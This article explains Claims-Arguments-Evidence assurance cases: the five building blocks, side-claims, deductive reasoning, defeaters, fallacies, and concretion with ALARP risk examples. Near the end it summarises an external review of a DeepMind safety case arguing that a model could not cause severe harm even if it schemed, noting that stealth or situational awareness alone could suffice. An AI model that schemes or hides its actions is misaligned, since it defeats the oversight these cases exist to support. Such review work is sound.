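# The five building blocks of Claims-Arguments-Evidence assurance cases

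## Claims, arguments, evidence and the five types of step

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has some critical property such as safety or security. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. Companies write assurance cases for nuclear protection systems, railways, aircraft, weapons and medical devices, often because a regulator requires them. Claims-Arguments-Evidence, or CAE, is one of the two most widely used ways of writing them. Adelard, a London safety consultancy with ties to City University, developed it. In 2014 Robin Bloomfield, a founding partner of Adelard, and Kateryna Netkachova, a researcher at City, proposed building the argument of a CAE case from only five types of step, which they called building blocks.

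### Why "the system is safe" needs an argument

Assurance used to be mainly a response to past accidents. Investigators studied them, regulators wrote down the practices that would have prevented them, and manufacturers documented that they had followed those practices. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, the computer scientist John Rushby (2015) considers this approach effective where people apply it diligently, as with building codes, but it does not anticipate new kinds of failure. Even modern guidelines share this weakness to some degree. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, lists 71 objectives for the most critical programs without explaining why meeting them is enough. A manufacturer with a better method may propose it instead, but must show that it achieves the same end, which is hard when nobody has published the reasoning behind the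 original list.

Anyone making an assurance case has to write that reasoning down. *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, defines a safety case as a set of documented evidence that shows, by sound and persuasive reasoning, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular surroundings. The use and surroundings matter because a component is neither safe nor unsafe on its own. For example, if a system only advises a human operator, a slow answer may do no harm, but an inaccurate one could be dangerous.

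Test results alone cannot show that a plant is safe. Engineers can record that a valve closed within two seconds in each of a thousand trials, but whether the plant is safe also depends on how fast the valve has to close, whether the trials resembled real use, and what else in the plant might fail. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote model safety arguments for autonomous systems, argue more generally that a top claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague for evidence to support or refute directly. Rushby adds that the claim covers every circumstance the system will meet and everything that could go wrong in it, and that engineers have only finite resources to explore these potentially infinite possibilities.

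So the author breaks the top claim into narrower ones until evidence can settle them. No test can establish that "the plant is safe", for example, but "the protection system shuts the plant down when the temperature exceeds 500 degrees" is much closer to something an engineer can check.

### The three elements

Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a short guide to the notation, defines a claim as a statement that a reader can assess as true or false. A claim can be broad, such as that a system is adequately safe during shutdown, or narrow, such as "Unit testing is complete". Evidence is a reference to something outside the argument, such as a hardware reliability report. The argument describes how the author gets from the evidence to the claim, for instance "argue by considering safety of subsystems". ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the international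 standard for assurance cases, similarly distinguishes claims, which assert properties of a system, from inferences, which derive claims from premises.

The top claim is the one that the whole case must establish, and a subclaim is a claim that an author uses to support another claim. In Adelard's notation, the argument is optional. An author may connect a claim directly to its support if the approach is straightforward or the audience will understand it. Omitting the argument is convenient but causes many of the problems in these cases, because readers are less able to reconstruct the connection than any other part of the case.

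### Toulmin's warrant and the side-claim

The idea that this connection should be stated separately comes from the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who published a model of argument in the 1950s. Hitchcock and Verheij (2006), in *Arguing on the Toulmin Model*, explain the idea through the challenges a speaker might face. Someone makes a claim, and a questioner asks, "What have you got to go on?" The speaker replies with facts, which Toulmin called data or grounds. The questioner may accept all of them and still ask, "How do you get there?" The speaker then needs a warrant, a general statement that facts of this kind entitle people to make claims of that kind.

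In Toulmin's example, the claim is that Harry is a British subject and the datum is his birth in Bermuda. The warrant is that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. If the questioner doubts the warrant, the speaker gives backing for it, here the nationality laws. Toulmin also allowed for rebuttals, which are circumstances in which the warrant would not apply to a particular case. Harry's parents might have been foreigners, or he might since have become an American.

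Bishop and colleagues match CAE's claims to Toulmin's claims, its evidence to his grounds, and its arguments to his warrant and backing combined. They suggest that in engineering the backing might be the validation of a scientific law that the author relies on.

When one element combines the two, a reader who finds "argue by considering safety of subsystems" learns which approach the author took but not when that approach is valid. The building blocks therefore add a side-warrant, which later writers call a side-claim, to the older notation. This extra claim states the conditions under which a step's subclaims or evidence establish the claim above them. It also partly serves the purpose of Toulmin's rebuttals, because an author who asserts that the conditions hold is in effect denying that any of the exceptions applies.

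Rushby thinks Toulmin's influence on assurance cases is unfortunate. In classical logic, anyone who accepts A, and accepts that A implies B, must accept B, whatever A and B are about. Toulmin gave up this separation of reasoning from subject matter because he had in mind disputes in fields like ethics and aesthetics, where the parties may not agree on their premises. Rushby thinks assurance cases should keep the separation, even if they have to adjust classical logic to allow for steps that fall short of proof. The side-claim partly answers his complaint. Once the conditions of a step are stated as a claim, a reviewer can ask whether the subclaims and the side-claim together imply the claim above, which is a question of logic, and then ask an engineer whether the side-claim is true.

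### The parts of a block

Every block is a special case of one general form, whose parts Rushby describes. Suppose an author wants to show that a program never raises a runtime exception, an error that interrupts a program while it is running. That statement is the parent claim, which the step supports. The argument node sits below it and names the kind of step, here a division of the program into its components. In CAE, this node usually also holds the justification, the author's explanation of why the step is reasonable. The subclaims sit below the argument node, one for each component, stating that the component raises no exceptions.

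The side-claim attaches to the same node. Here it might state that the listed components make up the whole program and that connecting them introduces no new exceptions. Without it, a reader could easily object that a component that ran without exceptions on every input its developers tried may still crash when a connected component passes it a zero to divide by.

The two remaining parts are backing and system information, which Rushby treats as adding to a reviewer's confidence in the step. Backing supports the justification, much as it did for Toulmin. For this program, it could be the definition of the programming language, which specifies the operations that can raise an exception. System information describes the thing under discussion and could be a design document listing the components.

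Rushby reads the side-claim as essentially an assumption, but Bloomfield and colleagues treat it as a claim that may itself need an argument. In one of their model arguments, they replace the claim that a system has some property with the claim that it meets a list of requirements. The side-claim is that the two claims are equivalent, and they support it by arguing that the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid.

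Blocks join together because a subclaim of one can be the parent claim of the next. *Tool Support for Assurance Case Building Blocks* (Netkachova, Netkachov and Bloomfield, 2015) describes software for drawing such cases, with built-in rules for joining blocks. Each claim may rest on only one argument, and each argument may support only one claim. An argument needs at least one subclaim or item of evidence beneath it, while evidence has nothing beneath it. The same subclaim or item of evidence may serve several arguments, so the diagram need not be a tree.

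### The five blocks

Netkachova and colleagues write a claim as P(X), meaning that an object X has a property P. The blocks differ in what the person writing the case does with that expression. Most of the examples below are Rushby's.

| Block | What the author does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | The author gives some aspect of the claim a more precise definition. | "The system is safe" becomes a limit on the probability of particular failures. |
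| Decomposition | The author divides some aspect of the claim into parts and argues for each part. | An aircraft system works on the ground, in the air and in the transition between them, so it works throughout a flight. |
| Substitution | The author replaces a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent object. | Analysis shows that a model of the system has a property, so the real system has it too. |
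| Calculation or proof | The author computes or proves some value in the claim from other claims. | The average time to retrieve data follows from the speeds of the cache and the main memory and the chance that the data are in the cache. |
| Evidence incorporation | The author connects a claim to the evidence that directly supports it. | A reliability report supports a claim about how often the hardware fails. |

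Adelard already had another way of sorting arguments. Bishop and colleagues distinguished deterministic arguments, such as formal proofs, from probabilistic ones, such as statistical estimates of reliability, and qualitative ones, such as appeals to staff skill or compliance with a standard. Other things being equal, they preferred them in that order. This ranking tells an assessor which kinds of reasoning to prefer, but gives an author little help in structuring the next step. The blocks help with that structure, and a single type can include reasoning of very different strength. For example, a calculation may be a mechanically checked proof or an estimate that relies on a rough probability.

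### Where the five came from

Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014), in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, derived the blocks from "an empirical analysis of the real case structures". Netkachova and colleagues (2015) report that the cases came from defence, medicine, finance and nuclear power, and that the five blocks could capture "most of what was being expressed". Neither the abstract of the 2014 paper nor the 2015 account gives the number of cases or explains how they were chosen and their steps classified. The 2015 account also doesn't describe what the blocks failed to capture.

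The set is best read as a summary by experienced practitioners. Their judgment deserves some weight, because Adelard's staff had been developing and assessing safety cases since the 1980s, when they worked on the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station. But "most" could mean 60% of steps or 95%, and another team sorting the same cases might have settled on four types or seven.

The building blocks were introduced because people writing assurance cases had too many choices. Netkachova and colleagues describe many styles in use, some able to express more than others, which made it hard to compare cases or give the diagrams a rigorous meaning. For example, users of the Goal Structuring Notation, the main rival to CAE, from the University of York, often link a goal directly to its subgoals and leave out the reasoning between them. Rushby worries that each reader then fills in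 the missing step differently.

With a fixed set of blocks, the author asks which block fits best rather than what to do next. Netkachova and colleagues drew a cheat sheet in the form of a hand to help with this choice. Their software also filled in much of a block's wording, including the side-claim, in ordinary language or a more mathematical form, and users could edit all of it. Rushby, who was not one of the designers, saw another advantage in working with single steps, because a side-claim can state accurately when one step is sound, whereas the conditions for reusing a whole ready-made argument are much harder to specify.

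Industry has adopted the blocks. City, University of London's *Reducing risk in computer-based systems by using a "claims, arguments evidence" framework*, a submission to the UK's national assessment of research, describes them as a core part of the International Atomic Energy Agency's 2018 guidance on nuclear software. It also reports that more than 100 people from a major hazards site had completed a course in using them. The university was arguing for its own influence, and its evidence is about adoption. The submission does not show whether a case built from blocks is more likely to be right than a free-form case, or whether its errors are easier to find.

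In 2014 the blocks were an aid to authors, but Assurance 2.0, a stricter method that Bloomfield has developed with Rushby, restricts authors to them. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) allows "just 5 kinds" of argument node, the same five. Each node carries a written justification, which may cite a theory, meaning a body of knowledge kept outside the argument, such as the statistics of software testing. Bloomfield and Rushby also ask that steps be deductive wherever possible, so that the parent claim must be true if the subclaims and the side-claim are. Authors now have to recast any reasoning that fits none of the five types, including any that the original review's "most" did not cover.

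## What makes a step sound: side-claims and the demand for deduction

Engineers often accept inductive steps in an assurance case, in which the subclaims make the parent claim likely but do not guarantee it. In *Assurance 2.0*, the manifesto for their method, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) want steps to be deductive instead, and they rely mainly on side-claims to achieve this.

### The logical form of a step

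One example is a step supporting the claim that a test process is sound. It has three subclaims: the test oracle (the means of judging whether each test result is correct) is sound, the test procedure is sound, and the engineers tested the actual software. The side-claim is that nothing else threatens the soundness of the process.

Let S stand for the side-claim, P₁, P₂ and P₃ for the subclaims and C for the parent claim. The step then has the form that Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, give for blocks in general:

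S → ((P₁ ∧ P₂ ∧ P₃) → C)

The arrow means "implies" and ∧ means "and". If nothing else threatens the process, the three subclaims together imply that it is sound. This formula is equivalent to a simpler one:

(S ∧ P₁ ∧ P₂ ∧ P₃) → C

An implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Both formulas are therefore false in exactly one case, when S and all three subclaims are true and C is false. Logically, the side-claim is one more premise. If it is false, the step gives no reason to believe C, however good the subclaims are.

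Authors still keep the side-claim separate because it is about the list of subclaims, whereas the subclaims are about the tests. A reviewer can check the oracle by examining it, but to check that the list is complete, they need to know how testing goes wrong in general. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) adds that the separation simplifies the main argument and gives side-claims the attention they need.

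### Valid and sound arguments

An argument built from such steps is valid if the claim one step establishes is exactly the claim that the step above it uses. Drawing software largely guarantees this, because each claim appears only once in the diagram and both steps point to it. For the argument to be sound, every step and item of evidence must also be well enough justified for people to accept it.

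An author can join steps correctly and still be badly wrong. Here is a small argument adapted from Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments*:

- Engineers reviewed the code.
- The code passed its unit tests, which check its parts separately.
- Any code that engineers have reviewed and that passes its unit tests meets its deadlines.
- Therefore, this code meets its deadlines.

The argument is valid, because anyone who accepts the first three statements has to accept the fourth. But it is unsound, because the third statement is false. The parts of a program can all work correctly while the whole runs too slowly. Software that checks only how the claims connect would pass this argument.

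So people have to judge the premises. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish reasoning steps, which people accept because they understand the system and the author's justification, from evidence steps, which people accept because of what somebody observed or measured.

### The missing premise

The NASA engineer Michael Holloway illustrated assurance cases with the example of a teenager, Jon, who wants his friend Tim to drive him to a game. Jon's father asks for an argument that Tim is a safe driver. The argument has four subclaims: Tim has met the legal requirements, has not had an accident, has a reputation for driving safely, and has nothing going on in his life that might make him drive worse than usual. Bloomfield and Rushby find these reasonable but ask whether they are enough. All four could be true of someone who has never driven in the dark.

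Their case for deductive steps can be set out as five premises:

1. If a step is inductive, its subclaims can all be true while its parent claim is false.
2. In that situation, either the step is fallacious or it lacks a premise, M, that would rule the situation out.
3. Anyone who relies on the step is relying on M, whether or not they have thought about it.
4. M may be false, and that may be the very flaw that makes the system unsafe.
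5. People can examine M only once somebody has stated it.

The author should therefore make the step deductive by stating M, either as another subclaim or in the side-claim. Bloomfield and Rushby write that every inductive step "harbors an anonymous doubt". Once Jon's father has written down "Tim has enough experience of driving at night", he can ask Tim about it.

The third premise is the most open to question. Jon's father may think that Tim's record makes him probably safe, without believing any principle that would make him certainly safe, and his reasoning seems to leave nothing out. Bloomfield and Rushby can answer that M does not have to be certain either, because they ask only that premises be "reasonable or plausible", which makes the conclusion reasonable or plausible too. On this view, the father's "probably" describes his confidence in M rather than the step from M to the conclusion.

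They also want a finished case to read much like a proof, so that reviewers can check it one step at a time. Inductive steps make this harder, because even if each step usually holds, the whole chain may not. Their manifesto still allows exceptions. Reasoning should be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary", and authors must acknowledge any gap they cannot close.

### Recording and resolving doubts

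Bloomfield and Rushby describe three ways to mark a step that may lack a premise. The author can label the step as inductive, which warns readers without identifying the problem. The author can add an unsupported subclaim that something may be missing, which makes the step deductive in form but leaves an obvious gap to fill. Or someone can attach a defeater, a specific reason for doubt, to the step or to one of its claims. Bloomfield and Rushby advise using only one of these for any given doubt.

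Defeaters are the most developed of these devices. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) explain how their software handles them in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*. A reviewer's defeater might start as a vague doubt, such as "I think there's something missing here", and later become a specific one, such as "this list omits a hazard". While the defeater is open, the software treats the node it points to, and every claim that depends on that node, as unsupported, so one open defeater can leave the whole case incomplete.

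The people writing the case then investigate the defeater in a separate argument. If the defeater is right, they have to change the case, and perhaps the system, unless the flaw is small enough to accept as a residual risk. If it is wrong, they can keep the investigation as a comment for later reviewers with the same worry. Sometimes they refute one defeater with another, but the second has to raise a new consideration, because simply denying the first leads back to the original claim.

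The software assumes a step is sound until someone attaches a defeater. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer this to a box that reviewers tick, because a defeater records the reason for disagreement. The drawback is that an unexamined step looks the same as one that a careful reviewer has approved.

Bloomfield and Rushby want the finished case to give indefeasible justification, which means its authors have answered the credible doubts thoroughly enough to be confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision. Some doubts may remain if the authors have consciously accepted them. For example, engineers may design a system to tolerate two faults, with good evidence that this is enough for any expected mission. A third fault could still occur, so they estimate how likely and how harmful it would be and decide whether to accept the risk.

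Authors also use indefeasibility to decide when to stop. The rule is demanding and somewhat awkward, because the people who decide that no important doubt remains may themselves have missed one. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest asking a separate team to build a countercase, an argument that the top claim is false.

### Does the side-claim only move the doubt?

Graydon thinks that most safety arguments contain reasoning like this: engineers looked adequately for hazards, and all the hazards they identified are under control, so all hazards are under control. An accident involving an unidentified hazard would refute the conclusion. The step would be deductive if the first premise said that the engineers identified every hazard. Graydon objects that this change would "merely relocate the unavoidable induction", because someone would still have to infer from an adequate search that it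 found every hazard.

Bloomfield and Rushby would agree that the uncertainty has moved, but they consider this useful. The claim that the list of hazards is complete becomes a side-claim, supported by evidence that a team diligently used an accepted method of hazard analysis. Reviewers then know where to direct their questions. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), a collection of technical notes on self-driving vehicles, likewise recommends the blocks for separating inductive from deductive reasoning.

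Whether the move helps depends on how well people can judge the new claim. Strigini (2004), in *Formalism and judgement in assurance cases*, points out that people use judgement in accepting any argument, however rigorous. Rigour means arguing the hard parts explicitly, so that people rely on unaided judgement only for easier matters, such as checking very simple logic. They have to rely on it somewhere, or the argument would never end. By this standard, the rewritten hazard step only partly succeeds. Reviewers can challenge "we found every hazard" more easily than an unstated assumption, but the engineers cannot establish it any more easily. Holloway and Johnson, in *Reducing Our Ignorance*, regard software safety as mainly a question of what people know and how confident they can be in it, which a deductive step does not settle.

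An author can also satisfy the rule trivially, by adding the side-claim "if these subclaims are true, the parent claim is true", which makes any step deductive. In Tim's example, the side-claim would be that anyone who meets the four conditions is a safe driver. Adding it makes the step logically valid but gives Jon's father no new information.

Bloomfield and Rushby guard against this by requiring support for the side-claim. They recommend that specialists develop a separate theory, in this case about driving safety among young men, that explains why certain observable facts are enough. The author of the case then only has to justify that the theory is credible and applies to Tim. This works well when such a theory exists, but without one the author is left with a side-claim that merely restates the step. People could investigate a useful side-claim without already knowing whether the parent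 claim is true, but a reviewer cannot use the rules of logic to check whether a side-claim meets this standard.

### Natural language deductivism and its critics

Bloomfield and Rushby call their style of reasoning natural language deductivism. The philosopher Trudy Govier introduced the term as a criticism. She argued that treating every argument as an attempted deduction misrepresents informal argument, the kind used in debate, where weaker or different forms of inference may be appropriate. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they are setting a standard for assurance cases, where a gap in the reasoning may hide a safety flaw, and not offering a theory of all informal argument. They adopt the label "with pride".

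This reply works if engineers can recast their reasoning without losing anything important. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) takes the opposite view for AI. It recommends combining deductive reasoning with inductive, statistical and analogical reasoning and with abduction (inference to the best explanation), because AI models are probabilistic and the conditions of their use are uncertain. In one of its examples, the argument is that a system for evaluating documents is safe because it passed all four of its safety layers (policy, testing, controls and monitoring). The paper classifies this example as deductive, but the conclusion follows only if passing the four layers is enough to make a system safe. Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to state and defend that kind of premise.

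An analogy can also be rewritten as a deductive step. "The new model resembles the old one, so it is probably safe" becomes "the new model does not differ from the old one in any way that affects safety". The second version is more demanding and easier to refute. It may also be impossible to show, in which case the author has to admit the step is inductive.

### Arguing by eliminating doubts

John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, assume that new information can always overturn an argument about a system. In *Eliminative Induction*, they propose that people should gain confidence in a claim by identifying reasons to doubt it and eliminating them.

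Defeaters can be divided into three kinds. Suppose someone argues that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. A rebutting defeater, such as "Tweety is a penguin", contradicts the conclusion. An undermining defeater, such as "Tweety is really a bat", challenges the premise. An undercutting defeater, such as "Tweety's species can fly, but Tweety is still too young", leaves the premise alone but puts the conclusion in doubt.

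Their engineering example is a medical device whose users enter settings on a keypad. The argument is that if the designers have dealt with all the identified design errors, they have dealt with entry errors caused by the keypad. The undercutting defeater is that they may not have identified all the relevant design errors. In Assurance 2.0, the author would instead write a side-claim that the list of design errors is complete. Both methods make the same missing premise explicit, the first as a doubt to eliminate and Assurance 2.0 as a claim to support.

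The methods have different criteria for success. For the claim that the keypad's markings are unambiguous, Goodenough and colleagues eliminate four of six doubts. The remaining two are that the people in the user trials may have been atypical and that the conditions of use may have been. They report these doubts as the reason for limited confidence, whereas Bloomfield and Rushby would expect a case's authors to resolve or deliberately accept them before calling the case complete. Bloomfield and Rushby also warn that authors can inflate a count of eliminated doubts with trivial variations, but Goodenough and colleagues care more about the remaining doubts than about the total.

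Eliminating doubts does not avoid the problem of completeness either. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) describes an eliminative argument as one that "identifies all sources of doubt", but showing that a list of doubts is complete is as hard as showing that a list of hazards is complete. The practical difference is that people writing an eliminative argument start by looking for problems rather than support, which may be the better habit when they want their system approved. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby have therefore made their software support both approaches.

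### The same dispute in AI safety cases

Some recent criticism of AI safety cases concerns arguments with no stated reasoning. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object to a CAE case in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence. They also object to cases that developers write only after building a model. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that tests are only part of the argument. Deductive cases have this problem too, since stating M helps only if the developers have good reason to believe it.

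Checking whether subclaims really imply their parent claim has nevertheless exposed faults in a case for a frontier model. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned. The reviewers found this top claim too broad, because the argument covered only harm through scheming in a particular internal setting. They also rejected a step that ruled out severe harm if the model lacked either stealth or situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances). A model with only situational awareness could still cause harm, and so could a model with only stealth if someone supplied the relevant information in its prompt. The reviewers recommended that the step require both subclaims, that the model lacks stealth and that it lacks situational awareness.

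The rule about deduction is useful because it makes reviewers look for such counterexamples at every step, though a careful reader might have found these faults without it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), a team found defeaters to its own case in four ways. Two were attempting a valid and sound argument and following the block rules, and the others were a brainstorming session and a review of doubts inherited from an earlier case.

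### Do the rules exclude known fallacies?

Bloomfield and Rushby say their rules are intended to exclude most known fallacies in assurance cases "by construction". The best test is a list of mistakes people have actually made. For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues had two reviewers read three real safety cases. The cases covered a reduction in the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe, a nuclear waste store in Switzerland, and the safety of European airspace as a whole. The reviewers found 45 instances of fallacious reasoning. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues used these results, along with philosophers' existing lists, to compile a taxonomy of 33 fallacies.

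The most common mistake was using the wrong reasons, although 15 of its 16 instances repeated a single inference. In the aircraft separation case, for example, the claim that the design of flight crew training was valid rested on four premises, but three of them were only that someone had specified parts of the training. The reviewers found 29 fallacies in that case but had only four in common, partly because one of them stopped marking the repeated inference after the first few times.

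Comparing these fallacies with the rules of Assurance 2.0 gives a mixed result.

| Fallacy | What the rules demand | How the fallacy can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Circular argument: the author uses the claim to support itself. | The links in the diagram must not form a loop. | The author repeats the claim in different words. |
| Fallacious composition: the author infers that the whole is safe because each part is, ignoring interactions. | A side-claim must cover the interactions. | The author overlooks an interaction, so the side-claim is false. |
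| Oversimplification: the author relies on a model without showing that it matches the system. | A side-claim must state that the model matches. | The model differs in a way that nobody has noticed. |
| Arguing from ignorance: the author treats a lack of known problems as proof that there are none. | The author must justify the claim that the list of problems is complete. | The search was too shallow to find the others. |
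| Using the wrong reasons: the premises have little to do with the claim. | The subclaims and side-claim must imply the parent claim. | The author asserts an implication that does not hold. |
| Equivocation: a word changes its meaning during the argument. | Each claim must match wherever it appears. | The wording matches but the meaning does not. |

The rules make only the first fallacy nearly impossible, and only in its simplest form. For most of the others, they turn a gap in the reasoning into a premise that is false or poorly supported. Both reviewers of the whole-airspace case noticed that it argued region by region without considering what happens when controllers hand an aircraft over to the next region. A side-claim about interactions would have prompted its authors to think about handovers, but they could still have asserted the claim without checking it.

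Graydon notes that none of the seven kinds of fallacy in the three cases is purely a fault of logical form. A computer that checks only form would miss them. It would also accept the argument that the Desert Bank is next to a river because it is a bank and banks are next to rivers. Graydon also surveyed twenty papers on making assurance arguments more formal and found no substantial evidence that doing so helps. Some of the proposals put claims into symbols that managers and safety assessors may be unable to read. Assurance 2.0 avoids this problem by keeping claims in ordinary language, but this leaves them open to ambiguity, which accounted for the ten language fallacies in the three cases.

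Bloomfield and Rushby have seen many cases that use terms inconsistently, and they are exploring whether large language models could rewrite claims more systematically. They also think that having only five kinds of step makes it feasible to list the likely defeaters for each and check every new case against them, perhaps automatically. Some of the entries could come from catalogues of real mistakes, such as the one since published in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025).

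## Concretion: replacing a vague claim with a precise one

Concretion gives some part of a claim a more exact meaning. That part may be the property, the system, the system's environment, or the period the claim covers. Adelard's sample claim that a system is "adequately safe" during shutdown specifies the period, but not the version of the system or how much harm is allowed.

In a typical Assurance 2.0 case, Bloomfield and Rushby put concretion near the top, before the steps that connect the claim to designs, models and evidence. The order matters because any vagueness in the claim carries over into later steps. Suppose an author first divides "the plant is safe" among the plant's parts. One team then has to show that the valve is safe and another that the temperature sensor is safe. Each team may define "safe" differently, so nobody could tell whether the two results together show that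 the plant is safe.

Bloomfield and Rushby point out that tests can show that a system performs correctly only if somebody has described what "correct" means. Their example replaces "the system shall be correct" with the claim that the system satisfies its high-level requirements, which state what the software has to do. They draw concretion and substitution with the same diagram because both replace one claim with another, but concretion is used to make a claim more exact.

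### Sharpening a claim about a shutdown system

Suppose a chemical plant has a vessel that can burst if it overheats. A shutdown system measures the temperature and closes the fuel valve when the vessel gets too hot. The assurance case begins with the claim "The shutdown system is safe."

It is hard to say what would refute this claim. If the system failed, its makers could reply that they had since repaired the fault, that the operators had been running the plant outside its normal limits, or that nobody was hurt. The author can rule out these replies by making five choices, one after another.

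| What the author fixes | The claim after the change | What could now refute it |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Version 3.2 of the shutdown system is safe. | A dangerous fault in version 3.2. Faults in earlier versions no longer count. |
| Operating conditions | Version 3.2 is safe during normal production. | A dangerous fault that appears during normal production. Faults that appear only during maintenance no longer count. |
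| Harm | During normal production, version 3.2 never leaves the fuel valve open when the vessel overheats. | A single occasion when the valve stays open. |
| Numerical limit | During normal production, version 3.2 leaves the fuel valve open on at most 1 in 10,000 of the occasions when the vessel overheats. | Too many failures in realistic tests. One failure is no longer enough. |
| Time span | The same limit holds throughout the system's first five years in service. | Evidence that worn parts will push the failure rate above the limit by the fourth year. |

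Once a claim has a numerical limit, people need statistics to refute it. For example, if the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, a series of 1,000 realistic tests would produce three or more failures in only about one of every 6,500 such series. An engineer who saw three failures would have good reason to reject the claim.

The time span helps people judge whether the limit is strict enough. If the vessel overheats twice a year, the system has to act ten times in five years, and the chance that it fails at least once is about 1 in 1,000. Over forty years, the chance would be about 1 in 125 at the same failure rate.

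Each choice also leaves something out. The final claim does not cover maintenance or the sixth year of service, so the author has to cover these elsewhere in the case or restrict how people use the system. The author could make all five changes at once, but separate steps make it easier for a reviewer to accept one change, such as the operating conditions, and reject another, such as the numerical limit.

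### When the precise claim is true and the vague one false

The side-claim of a concretion is that meeting the precise claim is enough to meet the vague one. The reverse need not be true. A shutdown system that failed on 1 in 5,000 occasions would break the limit in the table but might still be safe. Refuting the precise claim therefore removes the support for the vague claim without showing that it is false. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) treats a property and a list of requirements as equivalent, which is more than an author needs. To support a top claim, it is enough that meeting the requirements implies the property.

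The precise claim can be true even when the system is dangerous. Suppose the shutdown system meets every part of the final claim but often closes the valve when nothing is wrong, and each sudden stop releases flammable gas near the workers. The claim doesn't cover this danger because its author considered only what happens when the valve stays open.

Security claims are especially prone to this. Rushby gives the example of replacing "the system is secure" with the claim that it is secure against specific threats. If the list contains password guessing, infected emails and intercepted messages, the system may resist all of them and still be compromised by someone who plugs in an infected laptop during maintenance. The side-claim must therefore state that the list includes every attack that matters. A shorter list makes the precise claim easier to prove but the side-claim harder to believe.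 Unlike accidental faults, attackers can also look for whatever the defenders left out.

Rushby reported in 2015 that investigators had traced some serious aircraft incidents to faulty requirements for systems built in software, but none to faulty software. In those cases the software could be "correct", in the sense of satisfying its requirements, while the aircraft was unsafe. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues warn of a similar problem with self-driving vehicles, whose requirements might assume that pedestrians always use crossings.

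Bloomfield and Rushby describe two ways to repair such a gap in a step that has only one subclaim. The case's author can add the missing claim below the step, so that the shutdown system must also meet a limit on unnecessary closures. Alternatively, the author can add it above the step. The existing argument then supports only the weaker claim that the system is safe apart from unnecessary closures, and a new step combines this with a claim about the closures. The second repair leaves most of the original argument unchanged.

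### As low as reasonably practicable

Rushby considers concretion particularly relevant to regulators who use the principle that a risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Safety engineers usually use this phrase, while Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the Act, treats the two phrases as interchangeable outside formal legal documents.

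HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) gives numerical guidelines for a person's annual risk of death. A risk above 1 in 1,000 is generally unacceptable for workers, as is a risk above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have it imposed on them. Below 1 in a million, the risk is broadly acceptable for both groups. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues explain in *Risk tolerability targets* that a risk between these limits is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

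In the middle region, the highest risk is a thousand times the lowest for workers and a hundred times the lowest for the public. Suppose people living near two plants each face a yearly risk of 1 in 50,000. If the first plant has adopted every reasonable precaution and the second has refused to buy a £5,000 alarm that would halve the risk, only the first plant's risk is ALARP.

The limit on radiation doses works similarly. Workers are allowed up to 20 millisieverts a year, and the University of Glasgow puts the average annual risk of death at this dose, over a working lifetime, at 1 in 1,300. That is below HSE's upper limit for workers, but the university expects ALARP to keep nearly everyone well below the maximum dose. An employer whose staff received 19 millisieverts a year because it had not installed cheap shielding would meet the dose limit but fail the ALARP test.

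To apply that test, the owner of a workplace weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if there is "a gross disproportion between them". HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* takes this definition from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment.

Suppose a second fuel valve would cost £600,000, save £100,000 in damage to the plant, and prevent deaths and injuries that economists value at £200,000. The net cost is £500,000, or two and a half times the benefit to people. Under *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's guidance for inspectors of hazardous sites, the company cannot refuse the valve merely because the net cost exceeds that benefit. The cost has to be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and HSE does not define "gross". Inspectors also consider how high the risk was to begin with, so the same ratio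 may excuse one company but not another.

Even the test is open to argument. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out that *Edwards* was a personal injury claim rather than a criminal case, and that it predates the Act by 25 years.

A number alone is therefore enough to judge a risk only at the extremes. A yearly risk of 1 in 10 million is low enough for HSE, and 1 in 100 is too high for almost any job. In between, an author also has to claim that no further precaution is reasonably practicable. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues make this claim more precise by asking whether engineers have identified all the potential precautions and adopted the practicable ones. This is an improvement because a reviewer can now propose a precaution and ask why it is missing, but the claim still contains the vague word "practicable".

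### Who decides that a definition is good enough

Engineers can usually settle which version of a system they are discussing and how operators will use it. Choosing the harms and limits is different, because that choice determines what risks other people will bear, and the author of a safety case often works for the company that wants approval.

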